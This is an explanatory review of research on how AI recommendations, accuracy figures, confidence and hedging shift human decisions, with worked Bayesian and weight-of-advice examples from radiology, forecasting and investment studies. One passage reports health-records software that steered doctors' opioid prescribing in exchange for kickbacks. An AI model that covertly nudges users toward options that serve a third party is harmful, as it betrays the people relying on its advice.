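# How AI advice and explanations shift decisions made under unequal information and bounded rationality

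## Deciding with an adviser who knows different things

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system proposes an answer and a person makes the final choice. This is common in medicine and lending, and it also happens when someone asks a chatbot which laptop to buy. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists study how the proposal affects the person's beliefs and choices, and whether decisions improve. They distinguish the recommendation, which is the option or estimate the system proposes, from the explanation, which is any reasoning shown with it. The subject is complicated because people usually can't fully determine how good a system is or check its work. The person and the system have different information, and the person has limited time and skill.

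A doctor examines a patient and sees a cloudy patch on the chest X-ray. She thinks it is probably pneumonia (A) but might be cancer (B). An AI system trained on many thousands of earlier X-rays recommends B. How much she should revise her judgment depends on what she and the system each know, and their knowledge is unequal in four ways.

### Four kinds of unequal information

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave 227 professional radiologists the predictions of an AI system that had learned from 224,316 chest X-rays, far more than any one doctor sees. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the pooled judgement of five specialist radiologists as their standard. By that standard, the system was more accurate than 78% of the participants.

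The doctor, however, has private information because she has met the patient. The system in the radiology experiment used only the image, not the clinical history. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a cloudy patch on an X-ray that could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough, which the X-ray doesn't show, points to pneumonia, and without one cancer becomes more likely. Showing radiologists the clinical history brought their probability estimates 4.0% closer to the specialists' verdict. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) makes the general point that whenever people have information the model lacks, the pair could do better than either alone. But *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) notes that decision-makers in many settings have no clear picture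 of what information the algorithm has and lacks. A doctor in that position cannot tell whether the recommendation already accounts for the cough.

The decision-maker may also not know how reliable the system is. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 people to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21, with a system recommending an answer each time. Participants who were told nothing about the system's accuracy guessed afterwards, on average, that it had been right 67% of the time; the true figure was 76.3%. Advice can still help someone who is unsure how good her own information is compared with the system's. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) prove that such a person can guarantee herself an expected gain if her errors and the system's are negatively correlated, so that each tends to be right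 where the other is wrong.

Finally, the doctor may not know whose interest the system serves. *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* (2020), a notice from the US health department's inspector general (HHS-OIG), records that Practice Fusion, which made software for electronic health records, settled criminal and civil investigations. In the Department of Justice announcement of the same title, the company admits that it solicited and received kickbacks from a major opioid company in exchange for using the software to influence what doctors prescribed. Practice Fusion was a conflicted adviser, one that gains if the person chooses a particular option. An accuracy figure would not have revealed the kickbacks, so doubts about an adviser's motives call for different checks from doubts about its competence.

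### Three forms of bounded rationality

Even a doctor who knew all this would have limited time to consider it, because other patients are waiting. Bounded rationality means deciding with limited time, attention and skill, so some of the available information goes unused or gets used wrongly.

The term "bounded rationality" comes from the economist Herbert Simon. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), describes the classical theory of choice as requiring a person to know every alternative, work out the consequences of each, be certain how she will value them and compare them all on a single scale. Simon had begun to formalise a replacement in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). In his account, people search for options and stop at the first one that meets their aspiration level, a standard of what is good enough. He called this satisficing.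 The standard changes with experience, rising where good options are plentiful and falling where they are scarce. A recommendation can end the doctor's search early. If cancer explains the patch well enough, she may never consider a third diagnosis.

Other economists kept the idea of search but made it optimal. In George Stigler's 1961 model, a person shopping for a used car keeps looking until the cost of looking further equals the expected benefit. Simon thought the shopper could not do this either, because she would have to estimate the costs and returns of searching in a situation already too complicated for her. He did accept that aspiration levels that adapt over a long period might lead to the same choices.

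Models of rational inattention keep the optimising approach. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) traces these models to the economist Christopher Sims. In them, gathering information takes effort, and people choose how much to gather. Chen and colleagues describe a clinician who sees a risk score and then decides whether to review more records or order tests before choosing a treatment. The score changes what she believes and what seems worth checking. They therefore separate decision quality, the expected payoff of the final choice, from the effort spent reaching it.

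People also make systematic errors with information they already have. Agarwal and colleagues found that two such errors best described their radiologists' behaviour. The radiologists underweighted the system's predictions relative to their own judgement, which the researchers call automation neglect. The radiologists also treated the system's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same X-ray, so they counted some of the same evidence twice. The researchers leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from mistaken beliefs about the system.

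Limited time and faulty reasoning call for different kinds of help. A doctor who skips the old records because they would rarely change the treatment may be spending her time sensibly, and a tool that brings up the one relevant page would help her. But more information will not fix the problem if she reads everything and then double-counts the X-ray.

### Bayes' rule and a worked example

To say that someone gave advice too much or too little weight, a researcher needs to know the right amount. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, which takes a person's prior belief (the probability she gave to something before the advice) and yields the posterior belief she should hold afterwards. For the doctor, with the vertical bar standing for "given":

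P(B | system recommends B) = P(B) × P(recommends B | B) ÷ [P(B) × P(recommends B | B) + P(A) × P(recommends B | A)]

Suppose she puts 60% on A and 40% on B, and the system is right 73% of the time whichever diagnosis is true. Its recommendation is B. Then:

(0.40 × 0.73) ÷ (0.40 × 0.73 + 0.60 × 0.27) = 0.292 ÷ 0.454 ≈ 0.64

Of 1,000 patients like this one, 400 have B, and the system correctly recommends B for 292 of them. The other 600 have A, and the system wrongly recommends B for 162 of them. So 292 of its 454 recommendations of B, or 64%, are correct.

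So the doctor's belief in B should rise from 40% to about 64%. It should stay below the system's 73% because her examination gave her some reason to doubt B. If the two possible mistakes are equally bad, she should now act on B. If she had started out 75% sure of A, the same recommendation would have raised B only to 47%, and if she had been 90% sure, only to 23%. In both cases she should have kept to A. With two options and equal stakes, she should switch only if her initial confidence in A was below the system's 73%. But if missing a cancer is much worse than ordering a needless test, she should order the test even when the probability of B is well under 50%.

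The 73% figure is realistic. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave medical students advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that had answered 73.4% of a bank of prescribing questions correctly. But their questions had five options, which changes the calculation considerably. If a system is wrong 27% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the four wrong answers, it will seldom recommend any particular wrong answer. Its recommendation would then raise the probability that an option is correct from 40% to about 88%.

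An adviser's accuracy can also depend on which answer is correct, and a single overall accuracy figure doesn't show this. The system that Kovach and colleagues used was right about 83% of the time for people over 21 and 70% for people under 21. Its "under 21" answer was stronger evidence than its "over 21" answer because it rarely said "under 21" about someone older. If a person thinks an answer is 40% likely and the system then recommends it, she should raise her estimate to 73% if the answer is "under 21" but only to 65% if it is "over 21".

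The worked example also assumes that the system's errors are independent of the doctor's. If the same misleading shadow affects both, the recommendation adds less information than the formula implies, and if the system could only repeat what she had already taken into account, she should not change her estimate. The example further assumes she knows that the system is right 73% of the time. A doctor who believes it is right 60% of the time should raise her probability for B only to 50%, while one who believes it is right 80% of the time should raise it to 73%. Kovach and colleagues point out that when people do not know how a source produces its messages, there is no unique Bayesian answer without further assumptions about their beliefs about the source. An observer who knows the system's true accuracy can work out what the doctor lost by not knowing it, but that loss alone does not show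 that she reasoned badly.

### Overreliance and underreliance

Reliance is the extent to which a person's final decision follows the advice. Overreliance is following the advice more than its reliability and the person's own knowledge justify, and underreliance is following it less. In the worked example, a doctor who ends above 64% for B has overrelied on the recommendation, and one who ends below 64% has underrelied on it. Khanna and colleagues use a student's beliefs before and after the advice to infer how accurate the student took the system to be, and they count anything above 73% as overreliance. By the same reasoning, a doctor who moves from 40% to 80% has treated a system that is right 73% of the time as if it were right 86% of the time, and one who moves from 40% to 50% has treated it as if it were right 60% of the time.

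Many experiments use a simpler test. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter definition that takes the person's first answer into account, so overreliance means abandoning a correct answer for wrong advice. Both definitions depend on how the case turned out, which the person could not know when she decided.

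If the doctor sees 100 patients for whom she starts out 60% sure of A and the system recommends B, she will be right about 64 of them by always following it and 36 by never following it. Following is the better policy, yet the simple test would record 36 instances of overreliance. It would also pass a doctor who had good reason to be 90% sure of A, switched to B as soon as the system disagreed, and happened to be right. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) calls the simple test outcome-graded and proposes a strategy-graded one, under which deferring is appropriate whenever the system's expected performance is better than one's own. A single case of following wrong advice therefore doesn't show whether the reliance was appropriate.

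Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, show that the outcome-graded definition can also lead to contradictory conclusions. When a person with a system does worse than the system would have done alone, the natural conclusion is that the person followed it too little. Yet researchers who apply the definition to such results often trace most of the loss to accepted errors, which it counts as following too much. Guo and colleagues measure how often the person follows the system only in cases where the two disagree, and compare that rate with the rate of an ideal Bayesian who has the same information. They then divide the shortfall in payoff into reliance loss, which comes from following the system too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. For example, a doctor who accepts the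 right number of recommendations but for the wrong patients incurs discrimination loss.

Outcome-graded rates are still useful to a researcher when there are many cases and both rates appear together. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the advice was right in 75% of trials. Between two versions of the interface, the share of correct advice that people followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, while the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. People followed both correct and wrong advice more often, and were no better at telling them apart. Together, the two rates mean that people made the right call on whether to follow the advice in about 62% of trials with one version and 67% with the other, whereas the override rate alone would look like growing overreliance. Following the advice every time would have been right in 75% of trials.

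### Belief, choice and outcome

Experiments on advice measure three things that are easy to run together: whether a belief changed, whether a choice changed, and whether the result was better or worse. The doctor who was 90% sure of A and drops to 77% has changed her mind a good deal and will treat the patient exactly as before. The doctor who went from 60% to 36% has changed her treatment, and the patient may be better or worse off for it. Khanna and colleagues recorded all three, as the distance each student's probabilities moved, the option the student ended up thinking most likely, and the probability the student gave to the correct answer. (The share of the distance to the advice that a person's estimate covers, known as the weight of advice, is a measure of changed belief.)

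Advice can have a large effect on one measure and none on another. In the radiology experiment, seeing the system's predictions cut the gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the system's by 18.3%. On average, the radiologists' agreement with the specialists did not improve, because gains where the system was confident that a condition was absent were cancelled out by losses where it was unsure. Participants in the age-guessing experiment did improve, from 61.8% to 66.2% correct, though the system alone scored 76.3%. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), some studies don't measure reliance and only compare the result of the person and system together with that of the person alone. This comparison shows whether the advice helped, but not whether people followed it too much or too little.

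Records from ordinary practice are harder to interpret because they often contain only the final decision. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) follows 389 radiologists through 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists agreed with the system in 97% of the cases where it found no clot and in 84% of those where it found one. Only some of that agreement is due to the system's influence, since radiologists would often have reached the same conclusion from the scan alone. Measuring the influence requires knowing what the radiologist would have decided without the system, which the study's continuing work tries to estimate from the hospitals' gradual introduction of the software between 2019 and 2022.

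## How much weight people give AI advice

In the standard experiment on advice, a participant makes an estimate, sees the advice and then gives a final estimate. The first estimate shows what the participant thought before seeing the advice, whereas hospital records, for example, seldom show what a radiologist would have concluded without AI advice. Psychologists devised the procedure to study advice between people, and researchers now use it with AI advisers.

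### Measuring the weight of advice

From the two estimates and the advice, researchers calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a city official expects 200 businesses to apply for a grant. An AI system forecasts 300, and she revises her estimate to 240. The two forecasts were 100 applications apart and she moved her estimate by 40, so the weight she gave the AI's advice is 0.4. The weight would be 0 if she had stayed at 200 and 1 if she had switched to 300.

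The ratio becomes unreliable when the two forecasts are close. If she had started at 298 and ended at 303, the weight would be 2.5, although she changed her forecast by only five applications and may have done so for reasons other than the advice. If she had started at 300, the formula would divide by zero, and it would not measure any reassurance she took from the agreement. Researchers therefore often exclude rounds with small gaps and limit the ratio to between 0 and 1, and these choices can change the result.

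A weight of 0.4 also doesn't show whether she listened enough. That depends on how good the two forecasts are.

### The best weight for two estimates

Assume that neither the official nor the system runs too high or too low on average. Let σ_H be the typical size of her errors (their standard deviation), σ_A the typical size of the system's, and ρ the correlation between them, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated. If she gives the system a weight of w and her own forecast the remaining 1 − w, the expected square of her final error is:

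(1 − w)²σ_H² + w²σ_A² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ_Hσ_A

Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve. Setting its slope to zero gives the weight at the bottom, where the error is smallest:

best weight = (σ_H² − ρσ_Hσ_A) ÷ (σ_H² + σ_A² − 2ρσ_Hσ_A)

Suppose her typical error is 10 applications and the system's is 5. If the errors are independent, the best weight on the system's forecast is 100 ÷ 125 = 0.8, which reduces her typical error to about 4.5. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight is (100 − 25) ÷ (125 − 50) = 1.0, so she should use the system's forecast alone.

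The second result holds even though her forecast is no worse than before. To see why, suppose each forecast is an average of equally good readings. She has one reading, with a typical error of 10. The system averages four independent readings, which halves its typical error to 5. If she has seen none of those four, there are five readings in all, and a weight of 0.8 on the system counts them equally. But if her reading is one of the system's four, the correlation between the two errors is exactly 0.5, and her forecast adds no information to the system's. If she still gives the system 0.8 and herself 0.2, her reading counts twice as much as each of the others, and the combined forecast has a typical error of about 5.3, slightly worse than if she had copied the system.

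The curve is symmetrical around the best weight, so a person who gives the advice twice that weight is as accurate as she was without it, and one who gives it more is less accurate. When the best weight is 0.8, advice would make her less accurate only if she moved her estimate far past it. When the system's typical error is 20 and the errors are independent, the best weight is only 0.2, and a weight of 0.4 cancels the whole benefit.

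### Counting the same evidence twice

When two sources agree, how sure people should be depends on how much their evidence overlaps. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that 0.1% of patients have. A doctor and an AI system each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. If one flags a patient and the other's verdict is unknown, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient on independent evidence, the chance is 83.1%. But if the system has only repeated the doctor's reading of the same image, the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who mistook the repeated flag for independent evidence, an error economists call correlation neglect, would treat a patient who is very probably healthy.

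Amin and colleagues model when double-counting shared information outweighs the value of AI advice. The person and the AI each hold some of a common pool of cues, and the overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. She knows how accurate each source is but treats them as independent. Any AI improves her estimates if the overlap is below one half, but above that a weak AI makes them worse because it adds too little new information to make up for the double-counting. In one case they plot, she already has 67% of the AI's cues, and her own evidence is as precise as her initial background knowledge (precision is the inverse of the squared error). Their formulas imply that the AI helps her only if it is at least 68% as precise as she is. Once it is about 10% more precise than she is, the AI alone does better than the two together. If the overlap in this case were above 75%,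 combining the two would never be the best option.

Seeing the advice could never hurt a person who correctly allowed for the overlap, so all the harm in the model comes from how she combines the evidence. A better AI doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap. If it improves by drawing more cues from the same pool, the share of its cues that she already knows stays roughly constant.

The radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues is the closest test of this with professionals. To separate the radiologists' double-counting from their automation neglect, the researchers needed each radiologist's probabilities for the same patient with and without the AI. One group read the same 60 patients in four sessions at least two weeks apart, to give them time to forget what the AI had predicted. Another read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The researchers compared the answers with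 this equation, in which odds are the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log of final odds = b × (strength of the AI's evidence) + d × (log of odds from the radiologist's own information)

An ideal reasoner has b and d both equal to 1, and measures the strength of the AI's evidence after allowing for what she has already seen in the X-ray. Automation neglect means b is smaller than d. Someone who double-counts measures the AI's evidence as if she had not looked at the X-ray herself.

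Agarwal and colleagues prove that automation neglect alone never makes the AI harmful. A radiologist who underweights the AI changes her diagnosis only when its new evidence is much stronger than her own. An ideal reasoner would change it in all of those cases, and also in some where the radiologist does not.

Double-counting evidence can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a doctor is choosing between pneumonia and cancer. The X-ray favours cancer by 3 to 1, but the patient's cough and history favour pneumonia by 5 to 1, so the overall odds are 5 to 3 for pneumonia. An AI system that sees only the X-ray then reports odds of 3 to 1 for cancer. If its report reflects only what she already saw in the X-ray, she should keep to pneumonia. If she treats the report as new evidence, the odds become 9 to 5 for cancer, and she gives up a diagnosis that her private information supported. Giving the report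 too little weight can limit the harm from double-counting. If she counts it as new evidence but gives it only a quarter of its full weight, she still favours pneumonia, at about 56%.

In the experiment, AI predictions helped the radiologists when they were unsure and hurt them when they were confident. The radiologists had seen 50 example cases with the system's output, and the researchers had told them that it used only the X-ray. In a final survey, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate. It is therefore hard to attribute their errors to general distrust or to ignorance of what the system had looked at. The researchers calculate that, as long as the errors persist, most cases are best left to either the radiologist or the AI alone.

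Correlation neglect matters less when there is little overlap. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, tested a version of the overlap model on data from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker gave an answer and a confidence level, saw a response from either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and answered again. Across 2,199 answers from 315 workers, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. The estimated overlap was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. It was highest in mathematics, at about 0.20, and close to zero in moral reasoning. The data ruled out complete correlation neglect but couldn't show how much of the overlap the workers took into account.

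The larger problem was underuse. Kong and colleagues estimate that the workers gave the AI's evidence about 0.285 times the weight an ideal reasoner would have given it. When GPT-4o disagreed with them, they followed it 70% of the time. A simulated rule that chose the likelier answer based on the worker's confidence and the model's record on the question followed it in 92% of these cases, and would have raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%. With Llama, the same rule did 1.4 percentage points worse than the workers, probably because they could read the model's reasoning, which the rule did not use. Some of the shortfall in weight may reflect missing information rather than an unwillingness to listen, because the ideal reasoner knows how often the model got each question right in up to 50 attempts and the workers did not.

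### Private information and constant weighting

The formula for the best weight describes a whole class of similar cases. A person who sometimes has information the system lacks should adjust the weight case by case, which requires her to recognize when she has such information.

Suppose a shop's algorithm forecasts sales of 200 units for each of two days, and the manager's own forecast is 230 for both. On the first day, she knows about a street festival that isn't in the algorithm's data and usually adds about 50 sales. On the second, she has no extra information, and her forecasts are generally much less accurate than the algorithm's. Good final forecasts would be about 250 for the first day and close to 200 for the second. If she averages the two forecasts each day, she will predict 215 both times, which is too low for the first day and too high for the second. Her average weight of advice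 is 0.5, which doesn't show either mistake.

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026) reports an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's predictions in front of them. Participants tended to average their own prediction and the algorithm's with a near-constant weight, whether or not they had valuable information of their own, a habit the paper calls naïve advice weighting. They therefore followed the algorithm too closely when they knew something useful and not closely enough when they didn't, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In Guo and colleagues' terms, this is a discrimination loss, because the participants followed the advice in the wrong cases.

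The same researchers tested two remedies. In a second experiment, they showed participants which features the algorithm used, but not how it worked, and prediction error fell by 25%. In a third, they had participants use their private information only to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, instead of averaging, and error fell by 34%. The manager in the example would then start from 200 and add 50 for the festival. This also guards against double-counting, because she adds only what the algorithm lacks. But she must know what the algorithm has already included, and the radiologists still made mistakes with that knowledge.

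### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Earlier researchers mostly studied whether people listen less to a machine than to a person. Experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in 2015 suggested that they do, at least after seeing the machine make a mistake, even when the machine outperforms the person. This became known as algorithm aversion. In 2018 the same three researchers reported that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its output, even slightly.

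By contrast, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) compared the weight of advice directly and found that participants used advice from an algorithm more than advice from a person. The paper cites work from 1998 in which people solving logic problems agreed more with an argument when they thought it came from an "expert system" rather than a human. A follow-up found that this preference persisted after people saw the system make errors, so what people learn from an adviser's mistakes evidently depends on the setting.

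The two literatures are about which advisers people prefer. Neither establishes whether people give the advice the right weight, because someone can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a human expert's and still give both too little.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) found no clear difference in how much weight people gave advice from different sources. As part of a university course, 69 people played a game in which they acted as city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. After each first forecast, they saw a recommendation labelled as coming from the city's own "enterprise" AI, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, though the researchers had written all the recommendations beforehand.

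The weights that best reproduced the final forecasts, used as a measure of reliance, were 0.65 for the enterprise AI and 0.55 for both the personal AI and the human expert. The 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily, running from 0.42 to 0.79 for the enterprise AI and from about 0.36 to 0.71 for the other two. Each source also appeared in only two rounds, with different tasks and in the same order for everyone, so the enterprise AI's higher weight could come from the tasks.

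The enterprise AI's lead disappears when the weight of advice is measured differently. The researchers also calculated the weight for each round, left out rounds in which the first forecast and the advice were less than five units apart, capped the ratios and averaged them for each person. This gave 0.38 for the enterprise AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human, all lower than the fitted weights and in the reverse order. The fitted weights depend more on rounds in which the first forecast was far from the advice, whereas the averages treat a gap of 10 and a gap of 200 alike. A reported weight for AI advice therefore means little without the method used to calculate it.

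### Several advisers, and a choice with no right answer

People with a personal AI assistant often have more than one adviser. When Liu and Sinchaisri showed players recommendations from an enterprise AI and a personal AI at the same time, the fitted weights were 0.37 for the enterprise AI, 0.28 for the personal AI and 0.35 for the player's own first forecast.

A weight such as 0.28 measures an assistant's influence only on people who see its advice. In other rounds, players had to type a code within a time limit to see the personal AI's recommendation. They obtained it in 50.7% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 24.6% when it had ten, partly because many who tried the longer code ran out of time. Twenty of the 69 players did not obtain it in any of these ten rounds.

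This creates a difficulty for an organisation that gives advice and expects its staff to seek a second opinion. Liu and Sinchaisri show mathematically that, if the organisation can predict what the personal AI will recommend, it should move its own recommendation in the opposite direction. They tested a crude version of this, in which the enterprise AI recommended 460 if the true answer was 500 and the personal AI recommended 540. A player who averaged the two would be exactly right, but players also used their own first forecasts. With the fitted weights above, someone who began at 580 would end at about 524. The players' average error was 24.9 with the adjusted advice and 30.3 without it, but the confidence interval for the difference included zero.

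The weight of advice is harder to define when a decision has no single right answer, as is true of many decisions people take to an AI system. In Choi, Kim and colleagues' *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions divided a hypothetical balance among eleven investment products. They then saw an AI-generated portfolio and could revise their own, with a bonus that depended on performance. A random half saw an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo, and the other half saw a more cautious one from GPT-4o. In each half, 100 people also saw a short paragraph of reasons for the portfolio.

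The researchers placed every final portfolio on a scale from 0, the cautious recommendation, to 1, the aggressive one. The advice moved the two groups' average positions about 0.37 apart, so roughly 37% of the difference in advice passed through to people's choices. The usual weight-of-advice ratio can include changes people would have made anyway when they looked at a decision again. This design avoids that problem because both groups had the same chance to reconsider, and only the content of the advice differed.

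Participants gave the advice an average weight of 37%, but that figure doesn't describe a typical participant. Nineteen per cent changed nothing. Of those who revised, 95% moved towards the recommendation, and they made about half of the change it implied. The written reasons had no detectable effect on people's final decisions or on how much of the advice they took, although reasons do increase reliance in other settings.

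The two portfolios offered different balances of risk and return, and neither was correct, so it would be wrong to call this underuse. People who received the aggressive recommendation ended up with higher expected returns and more risk. The researchers detected no difference in the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk. The advice changed how much risk people took with the hypothetical balance, and they received one version or the other by chance.

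### Underuse of good advisers and overuse of poor ones

When a question has a right answer, experiments can show in which direction people err. Zonca, Giampino, Cherubini and Reverberi ran two experiments, published in *Communications Psychology*, in which 89 participants received advice from seven artificial advisers. Some advisers were more accurate than the participant and some less, according to the University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026). Some were overconfident or too cautious, and they differed in how well their confidence tracked their accuracy. One had characteristics similar to the participant's. Advice improved participants' performance, but by less than it could have.

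The researchers give two reasons. Participants consistently gave too much weight to their own judgement. They also had trouble applying what they knew about an adviser in general to a particular decision, as if they accepted that it was usually better than they were but thought this case might be an exception. Both problems remained when the researchers told participants how good they and the adviser were, information that the workers in ChatBench didn't have. The gap between actual and best possible performance was particularly large with the best advisers.

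Simple arithmetic shows why a weight that responds too little to quality would produce this pattern. Suppose a person with a typical error of 10 gives every adviser a weight of 0.4, and that all errors are independent:

| Adviser's typical error | Best weight | Final error at the best weight | Final error at a weight of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 7.1 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 8.9 | 10.0 |

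The same person gives the best adviser too little weight and the worst too much. She misses out on the most accuracy with the best adviser, although its advice still helps her a good deal. The worst adviser doesn't improve her accuracy at all, and if she gave its advice slightly more weight, she would be less accurate than if she had never asked. A general instruction to trust AI more would help her with the best adviser (first row) and harm her with the worst (last row).

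People can also give the same adviser too little weight in some cases and too much in others. A radiologist may give a system too little weight on average and still follow it too far on a patient whose history should have settled the question. For the same reason, changes in reliance over time are difficult to interpret. In the hospital records behind *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, radiologists at first rejected 30% of the blood clots that the software reported, but only 12% by the second year. Some individuals rejected half of these reports, and others accepted nearly all of them. The overall fall could mean that radiologists had learned how good the software was, or that they had stopped checking it as carefully. Researchers can't tell which from rates of agreement alone; they also need independent evidence of which reports were correct.

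## How accuracy figures, confidence and format change judgement

Radiologists who use diagnostic software, like the researchers who study them, seldom learn which of its reports were correct. People who can't observe an adviser's quality have to infer it from evidence such as a published accuracy figure, the confidence the system expresses, the questions it declines to answer, or its past results. They can also draw different conclusions from the same evidence depending on whether the advice appears as a percentage, a yes-or-no answer, or a short list of facts.

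### Published accuracy and the market for lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to explain how hidden quality can ruin a market. Some used cars are "lemons", American slang for cars with hidden faults. Suppose a good car is worth $10,000 to buyers, a lemon is worth $4,000, and half the cars on sale are lemons. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average value, $7,000. If owners of good cars want at least $8,000, they stop selling, only lemons remain, and the price falls to $4,000. Good cars go unsold, even though buyers would pay more than $8,000 for one, because the owners can't prove their cars are good.

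A company choosing software to screen job applications can see a test score, but not how the software will perform on its own applicants. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) recreated the buyer's side of a market where quality is hard to see, with 330 online participants. Prices were fixed and there were no real sellers, so the experiment tested how well people choose, but not whether good suppliers leave the market.

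In each of 30 rounds, participants judged a skin image, a loan application or a hotel review. They could answer themselves or delegate to one of a pool of ten simulated AI systems. Each pool contained three, six or nine "lemons", which were right 15% of the time, while the other systems were right 90% of the time. Participants got a new pool every round, so they couldn't find one good system and keep using it.

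Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system but also for one lemon in three. These high-scoring lemons stood for systems that do well on a test and badly in use because of poor training data. Bayes' rule shows how much the score was worth. In a pool with six lemons, six systems have high scores, of which four are good. A high-scoring system will therefore give the right answer 65% of the time. The same calculation for each pool gives these chances of a correct answer:

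| Lemons among the ten systems | System chosen at random | System with a high score | System known to be good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 90% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 90% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 90% |

Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time. A typical participant facing six lemons should therefore answer alone if she sees only names, but delegate if she sees scores. With three lemons, she should delegate in both cases. With nine, she should avoid even the high-scoring systems.

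The scores made no detectable difference to how often people delegated. Across both groups, people delegated in 60% of rounds with three lemons, 48% with six and 33% with nine, which was too little in the best market and far too much in the worst. But the scores helped them choose better systems. Participants who saw scores got about 1.2 more answers right per ten rounds with three lemons, and 0.8 more with six. The gain with six lemons nearly made up for the doubling from three. With nine lemons, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

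Experience was a poor substitute for the scores. Participants' estimates of the number of lemons barely improved, even though they found out after every round whether the answer had been right. They guessed too high when there were three lemons and too low when there were six or nine.

Another 30 participants faced nine lemons and one good system, but saw both the accuracy score and the quality of the training data, so they could always identify the good one. They delegated only 57.7% of their decisions to it, and got about five fewer answers right out of 30 than if they had delegated every time. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control or lingering distrust as reasons, but the experiment can't separate them.

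An accuracy score is therefore most useful when poor systems usually fail the test and good systems are common enough that a pass probably indicates a good one. In this experiment, a low score proved that a system was poor, because no good system received one. Real suppliers can choose which results to publish, so the figures they volunteer are weaker evidence.

### Confidence and hedging

An accuracy score describes average performance, while a confidence statement applies to a particular case. Confidence is calibrated if it matches the success rate, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

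Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right 75% of the time overall. Half of its answers are worded confidently, and 95% of those are right. The other half are hedged, and 55% of those are right. A person who is right 70% of the time on both kinds of question, and whose errors are unrelated to the system's, should follow the confident answers and otherwise keep her own. She will be right 82.5% of the time, which is better than either she or the system would do alone. But if the hedges appear at random, the system is right 75% of the time with or without them, and the same policy makes her right only 72.5% of the time. She would do better to ignore the hedges and always follow the system.

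Language models don't reliably provide this kind of signal. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), an overview of how people and language models express doubt, describes the models as often overconfident, even when their accuracy is questionable. A confident tone from such a model is therefore weak evidence that its answer is right.

Hedges can change how much people rely on AI answers. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had people answer medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers contained first-person hedges like the one in the title, participants agreed with it less and were more often right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal hedges, such as "it's not clear, but", had weaker effects that the researchers could not distinguish from chance.

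A newer experiment suggests that the effect of showing uncertainty depends on where it appears. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty marked on individual words or parts of words, on the relations an answer asserted, and on the answer as a whole. Marking individual words increased agreement with the AI without making people better at finding its errors. Marking relations or the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers. People who saw marked relations also checked less elsewhere, apparently because they relied on the markings instead.

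The first result may have occurred because a few marked words make the unmarked ones look verified. More detail about uncertainty did not improve judgement. A hedge helps only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones and readers use it to decide which answers to doubt.

### Declining to answer

A system can abstain instead of hedging. The system in the example above could give only the answers it was sure of, so the person would have no weak advice to follow by mistake. She would benefit only if she still followed the advice she did get.

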